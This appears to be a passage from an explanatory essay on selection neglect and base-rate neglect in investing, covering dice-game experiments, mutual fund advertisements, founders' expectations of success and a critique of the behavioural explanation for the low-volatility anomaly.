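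Suppose the investor sees a 5. The other two dice must then total at least 17. Of their 100 possible combinations, 10 do, so the true chance of success is 10%. Now suppose she looks up past projects in which her die also showed a 5, but can see only those carried out by another investor, who had looked at a different die and invested if it showed 8 or more. This leaves 30 combinations, three values of the other investor's die times ten values of the third:

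| Other investor's die | Third die needed | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 or 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 9 | 8 or more | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 7 or more | 4 of 10 |

Nine of the 30 succeed, so the visible success rate is 30%, three times the true rate of 10%. By being cautious, the other investor has removed 69 of the 90 failures from view, but only one of the ten successes. An investor who trusts the visible rate will invest €1 and get back 34 cents on average.

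The same happens with other dice. The next table compares the true chance of success with the visible rate when other investors require at least a 6 or at least an 8.

| Die she sees | True chance | Visible rate, others require 6 | Visible rate, others require 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 7 | 21% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 28% | 50% | 60% |
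| 9 | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 45% | 70% | 80% |

A risk-neutral investor who knows the true chances invests only on a roll of 9 or 10. If everyone trusts the visible rates, they all end up investing on a 6 or higher, because 6 is the lowest roll with a visible rate above 29% when the others do the same.

Barron and colleagues ran the game in Berlin with 192 participants in groups of three. Everyone knew how the dice determined success, so in principle they could have worked out the true chances and ignored the past results. They played 20 rounds under one of four conditions. The table compares the share of the ten possible dice values on which people invested in the last five rounds with the share that a person who trusted the visible rates would choose. The correct share is 20% in all four conditions.

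| Past projects people could see | If they trusted the visible rates | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All projects their partners considered | 20% | 28% |
| Only those their partners invested in | 50% | 36% |
| The same, but one partner was a computer that picked only successes | 58% | 42% |
| Only those their partners invested in, with everyone looking at the same die | 20% | 30% |

Hiding the rejected projects raised investment by 8 percentage points, and adding a faultless partner raised it further. When all three members of a group looked at the same die, the effect of hiding projects disappeared, as Jehiel's model predicts. People in that condition also saw only projects that someone had chosen, so a general tendency to get excited by a list of other people's investments would have affected them too.

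The increase of 8 points is only about a quarter of what complete selection neglect would produce, perhaps because participants knew the rules of the game. In two further sessions, participants who could see only their partners' investments and did not know how the dice determined success invested even more often.

### Mistaken belief or taste for risk

People in the Berlin experiment invested too often even when they could see every project. Some may have enjoyed investing, so it is hard to tell from a person's choices what they believed about the odds. Barron and colleagues designed a second experiment, online with 1,000 participants, to separate people's beliefs from their enjoyment of investing.

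Each person played the dice game once, with results from earlier players' investments to look at. The same person also chose whether to invest in two sets of lotteries with the same cost and prize as the game, but with stated chances of winning. In one set, these were the true chances from the dice game. In the other, they were the misleading success rates visible in the earlier results. Someone who likes risk will invest more often in all three tasks, so what matters is which set of lotteries the person's choices in the game resemble:

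index = (investments at visible rates − investments in the game) ÷ (investments at visible rates − investments at true chances)

An index of 1 means the person played the game as if they knew the true chances, and an index of 0 means they played as if the visible rates were true. For example, a cautious person might invest on two dice values given the true chances, five given the visible rates and five in the game. A bolder person might invest on four, seven and seven in the same three cases. Both have an index of 0, despite their different attitudes to risk.

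In the main version, with 202 participants, the average index was −0.09. About 47% of people invested exactly as they did at the visible rates, and another 25% invested even more often. Only 3% matched their choices at the true chances, and 8% fell between these two benchmarks.

These figures probably overstate selection neglect. Barron and colleagues found that people also invested too much in this version when they saw no past results, presumably because the true chances are hard to work out. Some people with an index near 0 might therefore have played the same way without seeing selected data. To address this, the researchers ran another version in which a total of 17 was enough for success. Without past results, people then came closer to their choices at the true chances. With past results, the average index was 0.26, and about four in five people still invested more than they did at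 the true chances, which is better evidence that the selected results misled them.

An experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, described in *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), suggests that people differ sharply in how much they correct for selection. Each participant had to estimate the average of six signals from a selected sample of them. Most either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it completely, and few corrected partially. A mixture of these two groups could produce a modest average effect like the one in Berlin.

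### Fund advertisements and attempts at a remedy

Mutual fund companies have an obvious reason to show customers their successes. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that advertised funds had a median performance rank between the 79th and the 100th percentile.

A good record is weaker evidence of skill when it is the best of many. Suppose every fund has an even chance of beating the market each year, and no manager has any skill. A single fund has about a 3% chance of beating the market five years in a row. A company that runs 20 such funds has a 47% chance that at least one of them will, if their results are independent, and can then advertise that one. To judge the advertised record, a customer needs to know how many funds the company had to choose from.

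Both novice investors and financial professionals in Koehler and Mercer's experiments responded to advertised results as if nobody had selected them. They did better when the advertisement made the selection clear. When the advertiser was a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds was enough to correct the error. Koehler and Mercer concluded that people understand selection when they think about it, but usually don't think about the cases they can't see.

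Other remedies have been less successful. Lifchits and colleagues told participants about the selection and made them acknowledge it, but the examples still had a large effect. Barron and colleagues tried leading questions to make people think about the problem differently, and a second table showing how many projects earlier players had invested in, but neither helped. Using two dice instead of three to simplify the game helped, raising the average index from −0.09 to 0.27, but most of the error remained.

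The difference may arise because people need something to replace the misleading sample. A customer who distrusts a fund's record can treat the fund as an ordinary one. Someone who distrusts the visible success rate in the dice game still has to work out the true chance, and someone who distrusts a list of five dropouts has no other information for the bet. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly. If it is right, an investor who reads about a successful founder would benefit more from learning the failure rate than from a warning that the magazine leaves out failures, though she would still have to give that rate enough weight.

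### When experience makes rare successes seem rarer

Research on learning from experience seems to suggest the opposite. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. Fifty students at the Technion in Israel saw the outcomes and probabilities in writing. Another 50 saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew a result from one of the gambles. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

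| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

People who had sampled the gambles acted as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. They avoided the gambles with a rare prize and accepted the one with a rare disaster.

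Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked 15 times, about half of them on each button. In the first gamble in the table, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize of 32. Across the problems with a rare prize, students who had seen the prize less often than its true probability implied chose the gamble 23% of the time, while the others chose it 58% of the time.

Suppose many people each follow 20 randomly chosen ventures, and each venture has a 1% chance of success. About 82% of these people will see no successes, and if they judge by what they saw, they will put the success rate at zero. The other 18% will see at least one success and put the rate at 5% or more. The estimates average out to 1%, but most of them are too low.

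*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between described and experienced odds. When people decided how long to sample, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome in 36% of trials. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) put the gap at about 19 percentage points when one option is certain and 7 points when both are risky.

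Sampling error doesn't explain the whole gap, because Wulff and colleagues still found one after almost eliminating that error. Klingebiel and Zhu attribute part of the gap to uncertainty about the odds, which they found affects people's choices. Someone who has seen one prize in 20 draws can't be sure of the odds, as they would be if they had read that the chance was 5%.

These results are compatible with selection neglect, because the buttons showed both failures and successes, in random order. People usually see too few rare successes in a small random sample, but too many in magazine profiles or among projects that other investors thought worth carrying out. Collecting more cases helps only when the sample is random. Someone who looks at 300 randomly chosen ventures has only a 5% chance of seeing no success, whereas someone who reads 300 profiles of successful founders still knows nothing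 about how many failed.

Most investors learn from both their own experience and other people's. Suppose an investor has backed 20 ventures, all of which failed, and has read about five famous successes. She will put the success rate at 0% if she counts only her own ventures, and at 20% if she counts all 25 cases equally. Her estimate therefore depends on how much weight she gives other people's successes relative to her own failures. Hertwig and Wulff regard it as an open question how far experience gained by watching others works like one's own.

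## What founders believe about their own chances

Founders seem like a good group for studying base-rate neglect outside the laboratory, because they have plenty of evidence about their own ventures and anyone can look up how often new businesses close. But to judge whether founders are too hopeful, we need to know the true success rate, which depends on what counts as failure.

### How often ventures fail

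According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34.7% of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating ten years later. About a fifth closed in the first year, more than in any of the next nine years. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, cites newer data from the same agency showing that 51.6% of businesses that opened in March 2019 lasted five years.

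Grimoldby (2026) explains in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that an establishment is usually a single place of business. A chain that shuts one shop therefore adds a closure to the figures, even if the company is thriving.

A business can also close without losing money, and one that stays open may for years pay its owner less than a job would. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, reviewed older studies in which 50% to 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within about five years. Those figures include owners who sold at a profit as well as owners who went bankrupt.

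Technology start-ups can close much faster than the average business. *Learning to Quit* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2024) followed 553 of them, and about 30% were still open after three years. Almost three-quarters of the founders in Hall and Woodward's study of venture-backed companies failed, if failure means that the founder receives nothing.

| What counts as success | Group | Share that succeeded |
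|---|---|---|
| Open after five years | US establishments that opened in 2019 | 52% |
| Open after ten years | US establishments that opened in 2013 | 35% |
| Open three years after joining the study | Technology start-ups in shared offices | 30% |
| Any cash for the founder at sale or flotation | Companies with venture capital | Just over 25% |

A founder who estimates her chance of success at 60% is slightly optimistic if success means staying open for five years. If it means getting any money out of a venture-backed company, her estimate is more than twice the true rate.

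### What founders expect

Cooper and colleagues surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About two-thirds had started their firm, and most of the rest had bought one. Nearly half were in retail. The median owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. Owners rated the odds of "your business succeeding" and of "any business like yours succeeding" from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

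| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| At least 7 in 10 | 81% | 39% |
| Certain to succeed (10 in 10) | 33% | 11% |

Among the owners, 68% thought their own chances were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. Owners with the usual advantages, such as a college education, previous business ownership or more starting capital, were hardly more hopeful than the rest. Nine such characteristics together explained about 1% of the variation in owners' estimates.

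Base-rate neglect doesn't explain the owners' optimism well. People who neglect a base rate treat it as closer to 50% than it is. The owners' average estimate for similar businesses was 59%, so neglecting it would have made them less hopeful about their own. Neglecting the true five-year survival rate would have made almost no difference, because that rate is close to 50%.

Neglect could matter more if the owners were thinking of ten-year survival. An owner who completely ignored the 35% rate and had no evidence about her own case would put her chances at 50%. To reach 81%, she would also need case evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, compared with about 8 if she gave the base rate its full weight. Base-rate neglect therefore makes such confidence easier to reach, but most of that confidence has to come from how owners judge their own strengths.

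Cooper and colleagues also published a table comparing the chances owners gave similar businesses with the chances they gave their own, which allows a rough test for base-rate neglect. The test starts with owners who gave similar businesses an even chance, because the weight they put on that base rate doesn't affect their estimate for their own business. They put their own chances at 76% on average, as if the evidence about their own businesses had a likelihood ratio of 3.2. The last column below shows what other owners should have answered if their evidence was equally strong.

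| Chance given to similar businesses | Owners | Average chance given to own business | Answer by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 202 | 72% | 58% |
| 50% | 860 | 76% | 76% |
| 70% | 321 | 85% | 88% |

Owners who thought most businesses like theirs would fail were almost as confident in their own business as owners who gave similar businesses an even chance. Comparing the top and bottom rows gives a d (the weight on the base rate) of about 0.44, close to the estimates from the urn experiments. This figure is crude because each row contains different people. Owners who tend to choose high numbers would do so for both questions, which makes d look larger, while careless answers about similar businesses would make it look smaller. Still, the table suggests that owners neglected the base rate and also overrated their own businesses.

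Cooper and colleagues compared the owners' estimates with the record of earlier businesses, not with how the owners' own businesses later did. Dawson and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, followed the same people over time and compared their forecasts of their own finances with what happened. Employees who later became self-employed had already been overestimating how well off they would soon be, and by more than employees who never became self-employed. Their optimism grew once they were self-employed. According to LSE's *Self employment attracts the optimist* (2017), optimism fell among people who left self-employment but stayed above that of people who had never tried it.

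These forecasts were about household finances in the near future, so people could make them without knowing how often businesses fail. They are better evidence that optimistic people start businesses than that founders neglect base rates.

### Betting on skill

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment that turned starting a business into a game. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, describe the rules. Each player started a round with $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. The entrants with the best ranks shared $50, and everyone who entered and ranked too low lost $10. Players who stayed out kept their money. Once a market was full, the total profit of all entrants was:

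total profit = $50 − $10 × (number of entrants − capacity)

With room for four, for example, the successful entrants won $20, $15, $10 and $5. If nine people entered, the five lowest-ranked lost a total of $50, so the average profit was zero. A tenth entrant would push the average below zero.

Every player faced two sets of rounds, one in which chance determined the ranks and one in which they depended on a test of skill, in most sessions a quiz about sport and current events. Players made all their decisions before they learned their ranks. More people entered when the ranks depended on skill. The same people had played both sets, so a taste for gambling could not explain the difference.

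Players also earned $1 whenever they correctly predicted how many people would enter. Using these predictions, Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the main problem was overconfidence, and that players had not simply underestimated the number of rivals. Like Cooper's owners, players could foresee that entrants in general would do badly and still expect to do well themselves.

The effect was largest when the invitation had told people that their earnings would depend on skill. Camerer and Lovallo attributed this to reference-group neglect, meaning that players overlooked how good the other volunteers were likely to be. Suppose someone knows more about sport than 70% of students, but only students in the top half volunteer. She will beat only 40% of the volunteers. If she expects to beat 70%, she is right about her own knowledge but has compared herself with the wrong group. Someone can choose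 the wrong reference class in this way and still give full weight to the base rate for that class.

It is unclear how far the result applies to people in general, since six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka closely replicated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women, and found only very weak evidence that ranking people by skill increased entry. Volunteers who knew that skill would matter entered less often than other people, mainly because the women among them did worse on the quiz and sensibly stayed out. In a second experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, people did not enter more often when skill mattered.

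The type of task also seems to affect whether people enter. In other market-entry games, people have crowded into contests based on easy tasks and avoided those based on hard ones. Grieco and Hogarth found reference-group neglect in their own experiment but offered a different reason for entering. People may prefer to bet on unknown odds when the task is one they feel competent at, even if they don't overestimate their ability. A founder who feels competent at software might start a software company and turn down an equally risky restaurant without misjudging the odds of either.

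### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people treat each problem as unique, and so base their forecasts on their plans and on scenarios of how things will go. This is the inside view. The outside view treats the venture as one of a class and starts from what happened to the others. On this account, founders can overestimate their chances without thinking they are better than their rivals.

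An inside view can be too optimistic even if every part of it is reasonable. Suppose a founder's plan has five steps, from a working product to a profitable second year, and each has an 80% chance of going well if the previous ones did. The chance that they all go well is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A founder who considers the steps one at a time may never notice how low that is. The plan probably also leaves out problems that sank similar ventures.

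The remedy is reference-class forecasting. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains, a forecaster first collects a sample of similar projects. The next step is to find out how they turned out, including how widely the results varied. The forecaster then adjusts for what is different about the new project, but only as far as the evidence deserves. One simple way to do this is:

forecast = class average + r × (own forecast − class average)

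The value r measures how well founders' forecasts have predicted differences between past projects, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose similar ventures took 30 months on average to become profitable, and a founder plans on 12. If r is 0.3, the adjusted forecast is 30 − 0.3 × (30 − 12), or about 25 months. In *The outside view*, Collins describes the simplest version, in which r is zero and the forecast is the average for similar ventures.

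In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only which city she lives in. The best first guess is the average for women there. Learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team is a reason to raise the guess from that average.

Most of the evidence for the method concerns large public projects. Collins reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that Bent Flyvbjerg's database of past projects has informed decisions about the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. Both projects still finished late and over budget. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use reference classes alongside traditional methods, but that advice isn't evidence that the method works.

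Kahneman once belonged to a team whose own forecast turned out to be far too hopeful, while a colleague's estimate, based on similar teams, was almost exactly right. Kahneman called that accuracy a fluke and said it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He argued more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer should be.

Past errors are good evidence that inside views are often too hopeful, and correcting for a consistent error should improve forecasts on average. To measure the improvement, researchers would have to forecast the same projects with and without the correction and compare both forecasts with the results. For ventures, they would also need a record that includes the failures.

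### Reasons for high hopes

A founder may know things that the statistics don't show, such as that a large customer has already promised to buy, and this can justify that founder's high estimate. But if founders' estimates are accurate, their average should still equal the share who succeed, so an average of 8.1 in 10 would require about 81% of them to succeed.

The owners in Cooper's study had one good reason to expect better than the usual survival rate, since most had already been in business for several months or more. If 20.4% of businesses close in their first year and 51.6% last five years, about 65% of those that survive the first year will reach the fifth. But this reason applies more strongly to owners who had been in business longer, and they were no more optimistic than those who had just started. The owners' estimates were also only weakly related to their preparation, which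 makes private information a less convincing explanation for their optimism.

Founders may also be a self-selected group. Suppose 1,000 people consider ventures that each have a 30% chance of success. Half put the chance at 20% and half at 40%, and only those who put it above 35% go ahead. Every founder is then too optimistic, although the 1,000 people were right on average. Dawson's finding that future founders were already too hopeful as employees fits this explanation. Individuals must still misjudge their chances for selection to have this effect, but their errors could be random or, as Barron and colleagues argue, come from looking only at projects that went ahead.

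Founders who need money or staff have a reason to state high odds. That probably explains little in Cooper's survey, because the respondents were members of a small-business federation and had no investor to impress. They may have been reassuring themselves instead. Cooper and colleagues suggested that owners exaggerated their chances because they had already committed themselves, as people do after they choose a job or bet on a horse. If so, their answers could be much higher than the odds they would have given when they decided to start. But Dawson's future founders were overoptimistic before they became self-employed, so reassurance after the decision can't be the only cause.

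A large enough payoff can justify starting a venture that will probably fail, and LSE Business Review's *Self-employment attracts people with an optimistic personality* (2015) points out that founders also value their independence. The chance to stop early makes a risky venture more attractive. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a trial year costing $20,000 shows whether a founder's idea is one of them. A good idea needs another $100,000 and then brings in $500,000. A founder who invests the $100,000 only if the idea is good makes an average profit of $20,000, whereas investing it regardless would lose an average of $70,000.

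- Paying the whole $120,000 at the start: 10% × $500,000 − $120,000 = a loss of $70,000 on average
- Paying for the trial year first: 10% × ($500,000 − $100,000) − $20,000 = a profit of $20,000 on average

A founder who knows these odds and doesn't mind risk will start the venture. Nine out of ten such founders will close their ventures within a year or so without having made a mistake, so a high closure rate is poor evidence of optimism. The ability to stop early also doesn't explain why founders would put their chances at 8 in 10, because a founder who knows the odds would say 1 in 10.

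### Founders who learned to quit

If founders stay too long because they overestimate their chances, teaching them to judge a venture better should make some of them close sooner. Bailey and colleagues tested such teaching in a randomised trial of 553 science and technology start-ups from 12 shared offices in the United States. None of the start-ups had yet raised money from venture capitalists or other institutions, and each received $1,000 for taking part. The researchers offered a random selection of them six weekly four-hour classes, a short version of a business-school course on starting a company.

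| Outcome | Start-ups offered training, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Still open after three years | 26%, against 34% |
| Time of closure | About 105 days sooner on average |
| Raised venture capital | 8.5 to 10 percentage points more likely |
| Largest number of employees | 21% to 28% higher |
| Founder started another company straight after closing | 9 to 11 percentage points less likely |

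Bailey and colleagues interpret this as rational quitting, with founders of weaker ventures realising sooner that they should stop. The trained group raised more money, whereas it should have raised less if the classes had merely discouraged people or wasted their time.

But the classes might have made some founders better at raising money and growing a company, and separately discouraged others whose ventures were no worse. Bailey and colleagues accept that some ventures that closed early might have succeeded. The amount raised also reflects what investors thought of a company, and a founder who has learned to talk to investors may impress them without having a better business.

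Bailey and colleagues do not report any founders' estimates of their chances of success, so the trial provides no direct evidence that founders' beliefs changed. Some founders may have closed their ventures because they learned how much work lay ahead and didn't want to do it, even if they thought they would succeed.

Even if the training corrected founders' beliefs, it may not have corrected base-rate neglect. The classes taught founders to assess demand for their product and explained how much they would have to grow to attract more funding. A founder who then saw that her company was growing too slowly could use this new evidence about her company to lower her estimate of its chances, without giving the base rate any more weight.

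The drop in founders who immediately started another company more strongly suggests that they had come to think less of start-ups in general, since learning that one product was weak would give them little reason to doubt the next. But they might also have discovered that they preferred a steady job.

Asking founders Cooper's two questions before and after the classes would help separate these explanations. If training only made founders more realistic about their own companies, the odds they give those companies should fall by a similar factor, whatever they thought of similar ventures. If it also reduced base-rate neglect, the odds should fall most among founders who thought ventures like theirs rarely succeed.

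## The argument that base-rate neglect makes volatile shares overpriced

People who buy shares also have to judge a company's chances of success. If enough buyers overestimate a risky company's chances, they push its share price too high, and whoever buys at that price earns too little afterwards. Baker, Bradley and Wurgler argue in *A Behavioral Finance Explanation for the Success of Low Volatility Portfolios* (2009) that this has happened in the US stock market for decades, and that neglect of failed companies is one of the causes.

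### What theory expects of risky shares

A share's volatility is how widely its returns vary, usually measured by their standard deviation. A share that gains 10% every year has a volatility of zero. One that gains 40% and loses 20% in alternate years has the same average return and a volatility of 30%.

Someone who owns shares in many companies has less reason to worry about the volatility of each, because one company's bad year often coincides with another's good one. The remaining risk comes from the tendency of shares to rise and fall together. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market. When the market falls 10%, a share with a beta of 1.5 falls about 15% on average, and a share with a beta of 0.5 falls about 5%.

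Most people dislike risk, so they should buy risky shares only if they expect a higher return. The standard theory, the capital asset pricing model, makes this exact:

expected return = safe rate + beta × (market return − safe rate)

The safe rate is the yield on short-term government debt. If that yield is 4% and investors expect 9% from the market, a share with a beta of 0.8 should return 8% and one with a beta of 1.6 should return 12%.

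### What a dollar became

Each month, Baker and colleagues sorted US shares with at least two years of past returns into five equal groups by volatility, measured over up to the previous five years. They then calculated how much a dollar kept in each group from January 1968 would have been worth at the end of 2008, giving larger companies more weight and ignoring trading costs. They repeated the exercise with shares sorted by beta. In 2011 they published revised figures in *Benchmarks as Limits to Arbitrage*, which also covers the 1,000 largest companies separately.

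| Where the dollar was | 2009 paper | 2011, all shares | 2011, largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least volatile fifth | $56.38 | $59.55 | $53.81 |
| Most volatile fifth | $0.61 | $0.58 | $7.35 |
| Lowest-beta fifth | $54.78 | $60.46 | $78.66 |
| Highest-beta fifth | $8.07 | $3.77 | $4.70 |

Inflation over those 41 years cut the value of a dollar to about 17 cents, so the $0.58 in the most volatile fifth was worth less than 10 cents in 1968 money. Researchers call the pattern the low-volatility anomaly, because volatile shares have earned less than steady ones when in theory they should earn more.

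Part of the gap has nothing to do with prices being too high. A share that rises 50% and then falls 50% has an average return of zero, but its owner has lost a quarter of the money. Volatility always reduces compounded growth in this way, by roughly half the variance:

compounded return ≈ average return − ½ × volatility²

In the 2009 paper, the most volatile fifth of shares had a volatility of 32%, which reduces the compound return to about 5 percentage points a year below the average return. The least volatile fifth had a volatility of 13%, which makes the gap less than 1 point. The table shows both the average and the compound return, measured above the safe rate.

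| Annual return above the safe rate | Calmest fifth | Riskiest fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By volatility, simple average | 5.03% | −1.64% | 6.67 points |
| By volatility, compounded | 4.24% | −6.69% | 10.93 points |
| By beta, simple average | 4.85% | 3.18% | 1.67 points |
| By beta, compounded | 4.16% | −0.59% | 4.75 points |

Compounding therefore accounts for about 40% of the annual gap between the volatility groups and about 65% of the gap between the beta groups. If the most volatile fifth had kept its average return but been as steady as the least volatile fifth, a dollar invested in it would have grown to about $3.50. That is still far below $56.38, but it reflects the difference in average returns more fairly.

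The simple averages are better evidence of overpricing than the compound returns, because volatility lowers compound returns even when a share is fairly priced. But the simple averages understate the puzzle, because the volatile shares should have earned more than the calm ones. The most volatile fifth had a beta of 1.70, and the market earned about 4% a year above the safe rate, so the standard theory predicts that these shares would earn about 6.8% above it. They earned 1.6% less than the safe rate, a shortfall of more than 8 points a year. The calmest fifth earned 2 points more than the theory predicts.

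The volatile shares do not seem to have been safer than they looked. People accept a poor average return on home insurance because it pays out when the house burns down, and they might accept one on a share that did well in bad times. But Baker and colleagues found that the most volatile fifth did badly in the crash of 1987, the downturn of 2000–2002 and the crisis of 2008, when its owners most needed the money.

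The size of the anomaly depends a good deal on which shares are counted and how. Among the 1,000 largest companies, the simple average gap between the volatility groups was only 1.9 points. A later paper, *The Limits to Arbitrage and the Low-Volatility Anomaly*, found no anomaly between 1963 and 2010 when all shares were weighted equally, and little once low-priced shares were excluded. The overpricing that needs explaining is mostly in small, low-priced shares that are hard to trade.

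### From Microsoft to an overpriced share

Baker and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for overpaying: a taste for lotteries, overconfidence and representativeness. Only their account of representativeness involves base rates. It contrasts a layman, who thinks of great investments, with an analyst who looks at the whole record. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Investors who wonder what makes a great investment picture famous successes, such as buying Microsoft shares at the company's flotation (its first sale of shares to the public) in 1986.
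2. These were small, speculative investments in new technology, of the kind that have volatile shares.
3. Investors leave out the many similar companies that failed.
4. They therefore overestimate the chance that such a company will succeed, and pay too much for its shares.
5. Informed investors do not correct the price.

The return figures support the claim that people have paid too much for volatile shares, and Baker and colleagues have some data on why informed investors hold back, but they did not measure anyone's beliefs. Their claims about what investors picture, what they leave out and how they estimate a company's chances rest on the Microsoft example and an analogy with a psychology experiment. Baker told the magazine ai-CIO that the work "started with an empirical fact" and that the researchers then looked for a rationale. That is a normal way to do research, but the low returns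 can't also test the psychological explanation, because the researchers chose it to fit those returns.

### Was Microsoft a long shot?

Investors may well think of Microsoft, because articles put its success in front of them. Gioino (2026) calculated in *Microsoft's IPO turns 40 today* that $1,000 invested at the offer price would have grown to about $5.5 million by the fortieth anniversary of the flotation. Gioino compared this with the average return on large US shares, but not with the return on any other company that floated in 1986. Such articles don't show that readers conclude that speculative shares are the way to get rich. Readers might equally conclude that they should buy good companies and never sell.

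The description of Microsoft as small and speculative is weaker. Uttal (1986) followed the flotation for Fortune magazine in *Inside The Deal That Made Bill Gates $350,000,000*. Microsoft then had annual sales of $172.5 million and was the second-largest maker of software for personal computers. Its pretax profits had reached as much as 34% of sales, and it needed no outside money to expand. According to Microsoft's *1986 Annual Report* (1986), sales had grown eightfold in four years, and the company had made a profit each year. The offer price of $21 was only about 13 times that year's earnings per share.

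Most technology companies that floated in 1986 were much smaller than Microsoft. In *Initial Public Offerings*, the finance professor Jay Ritter (2026) reports that the companies in that year's 77 US technology flotations had median sales of $13.0 million, about a thirteenth of Microsoft's. About a quarter were making a loss.

Microsoft could still have failed. At a meeting before the flotation, Steve Ballmer, a vice-president, described so many ways the company might fail that a banker said he would hate to hear him on a bad day. But an investor who bought small, unprofitable technology companies because of Microsoft would have put Microsoft in the wrong reference class.

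The Microsoft example also fits awkwardly with the data, because Baker and colleagues included a share only once it had two years of returns. Microsoft therefore could not have entered any of their five groups before 1988. They note that it returned 70% a year in its first five years, enough to multiply an investment by 14, but nearly half of that period came before it could enter their sample. Their figures describe volatile shares in general and provide little evidence about newly floated ones.

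### The failures that the argument needs

Neither version of the paper gives a failure rate for companies like Microsoft, although the argument depends on one. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) provides one, based on 8,883 US companies that went public between 1975 and 2020. Three years after the first day's trading, 59% had made no money for their shareholders, and 37.5% had lost more than half their value. Only 96, about 1%, gained more than 1,000% in five years, as Microsoft did.

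His figures also let us check whether small companies were more likely to become big winners. The comparison below separates small companies from larger ones at annual sales of $100 million in 2024 dollars, a level Microsoft had easily passed.

| Five years after the first day's trading | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number that floated | 5,007 | 3,876 |
| Lost more than half their value | 52% | 29% |
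| Gained more than 1,000% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

A smaller company was hardly more likely than a larger one to repeat Microsoft's success, and much more likely to lose most of its shareholders' money. An investor who studied only the 96 big winners would notice that 59% of them had been small, but not that 56% of the other companies had been small too. Being small therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which makes it almost useless as evidence that a company will be a big winner.

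A high failure rate doesn't prove that shares are overpriced, because a few large gains can offset many losses. The stock market as a whole does well even though most shares do badly. Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren’t Worth Owning* reports that only 41% of about 30,000 US shares beat short-term government debt over their lifetimes between 1926 and 2025, and that 46 of them produced half of all the wealth created. Evidence of overpricing has to come from average returns that include the big winners. Ritter gives these for companies that floated between 1980 and 2023. Small, unprofitable companies lost 10% on average over three years, which put them 40 percentage points behind the market. Profitable companies with sales above $100 million gained 40% and were only 3 points behind. Buyers therefore overpaid on average for the speculative flotations, but not for companies like Microsoft.

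It is uncertain why the failures have so little effect on buyers. Buyers may never have heard of them, which would be selection neglect, or they may know that most such companies fail but give this too little weight. In 2009 Baker and colleagues wrote that the layman largely ignores the many investments that failed, and in 2011 that he largely ignores "the high base rate" of failure. Each wording fits both explanations. Publishing the failure rate should lower prices only if buyers did not already know it.

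Baker and colleagues use Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on the conjunction fallacy as an analogy, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the experiment, many people thought that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Baker and colleagues suppose that she has a 1% chance of being a bank teller and a 70% chance of being an activist, which makes the combination 0.7% likely. They say that people who choose the combination ignore the base rate of bank tellers.

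But the size of the base rate makes no difference to this fallacy. If half of all women like Linda were bank tellers, the combination would have a 35% chance and "bank teller" alone would have a 50% chance, so choosing the combination would be the same mistake. The Linda experiment is good evidence that people judge probability by resemblance, but the experiment with engineers and lawyers would have been a closer analogy because it varied the base rate.

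### How a wrong probability becomes a wrong price

An invented share shows what overestimating a small chance does to a price. The share will pay 100 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success is 5%. Leaving aside interest and the dislike of risk, it is worth 5. A buyer who believes the chance is 15% will pay up to 15. On average the share still pays only 5, so a buyer at that price loses two-thirds of the money. In general:

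average return = (true chance ÷ believed chance) − 1

The mistake need not be extreme. A buyer who knows the 5% base rate, has no useful evidence about the company, and has a d (the weight on the base rate) of 0.59 will arrive at an estimate of 15%. That d is close to 0.60, the typical weight in Benjamin's meta-analysis.

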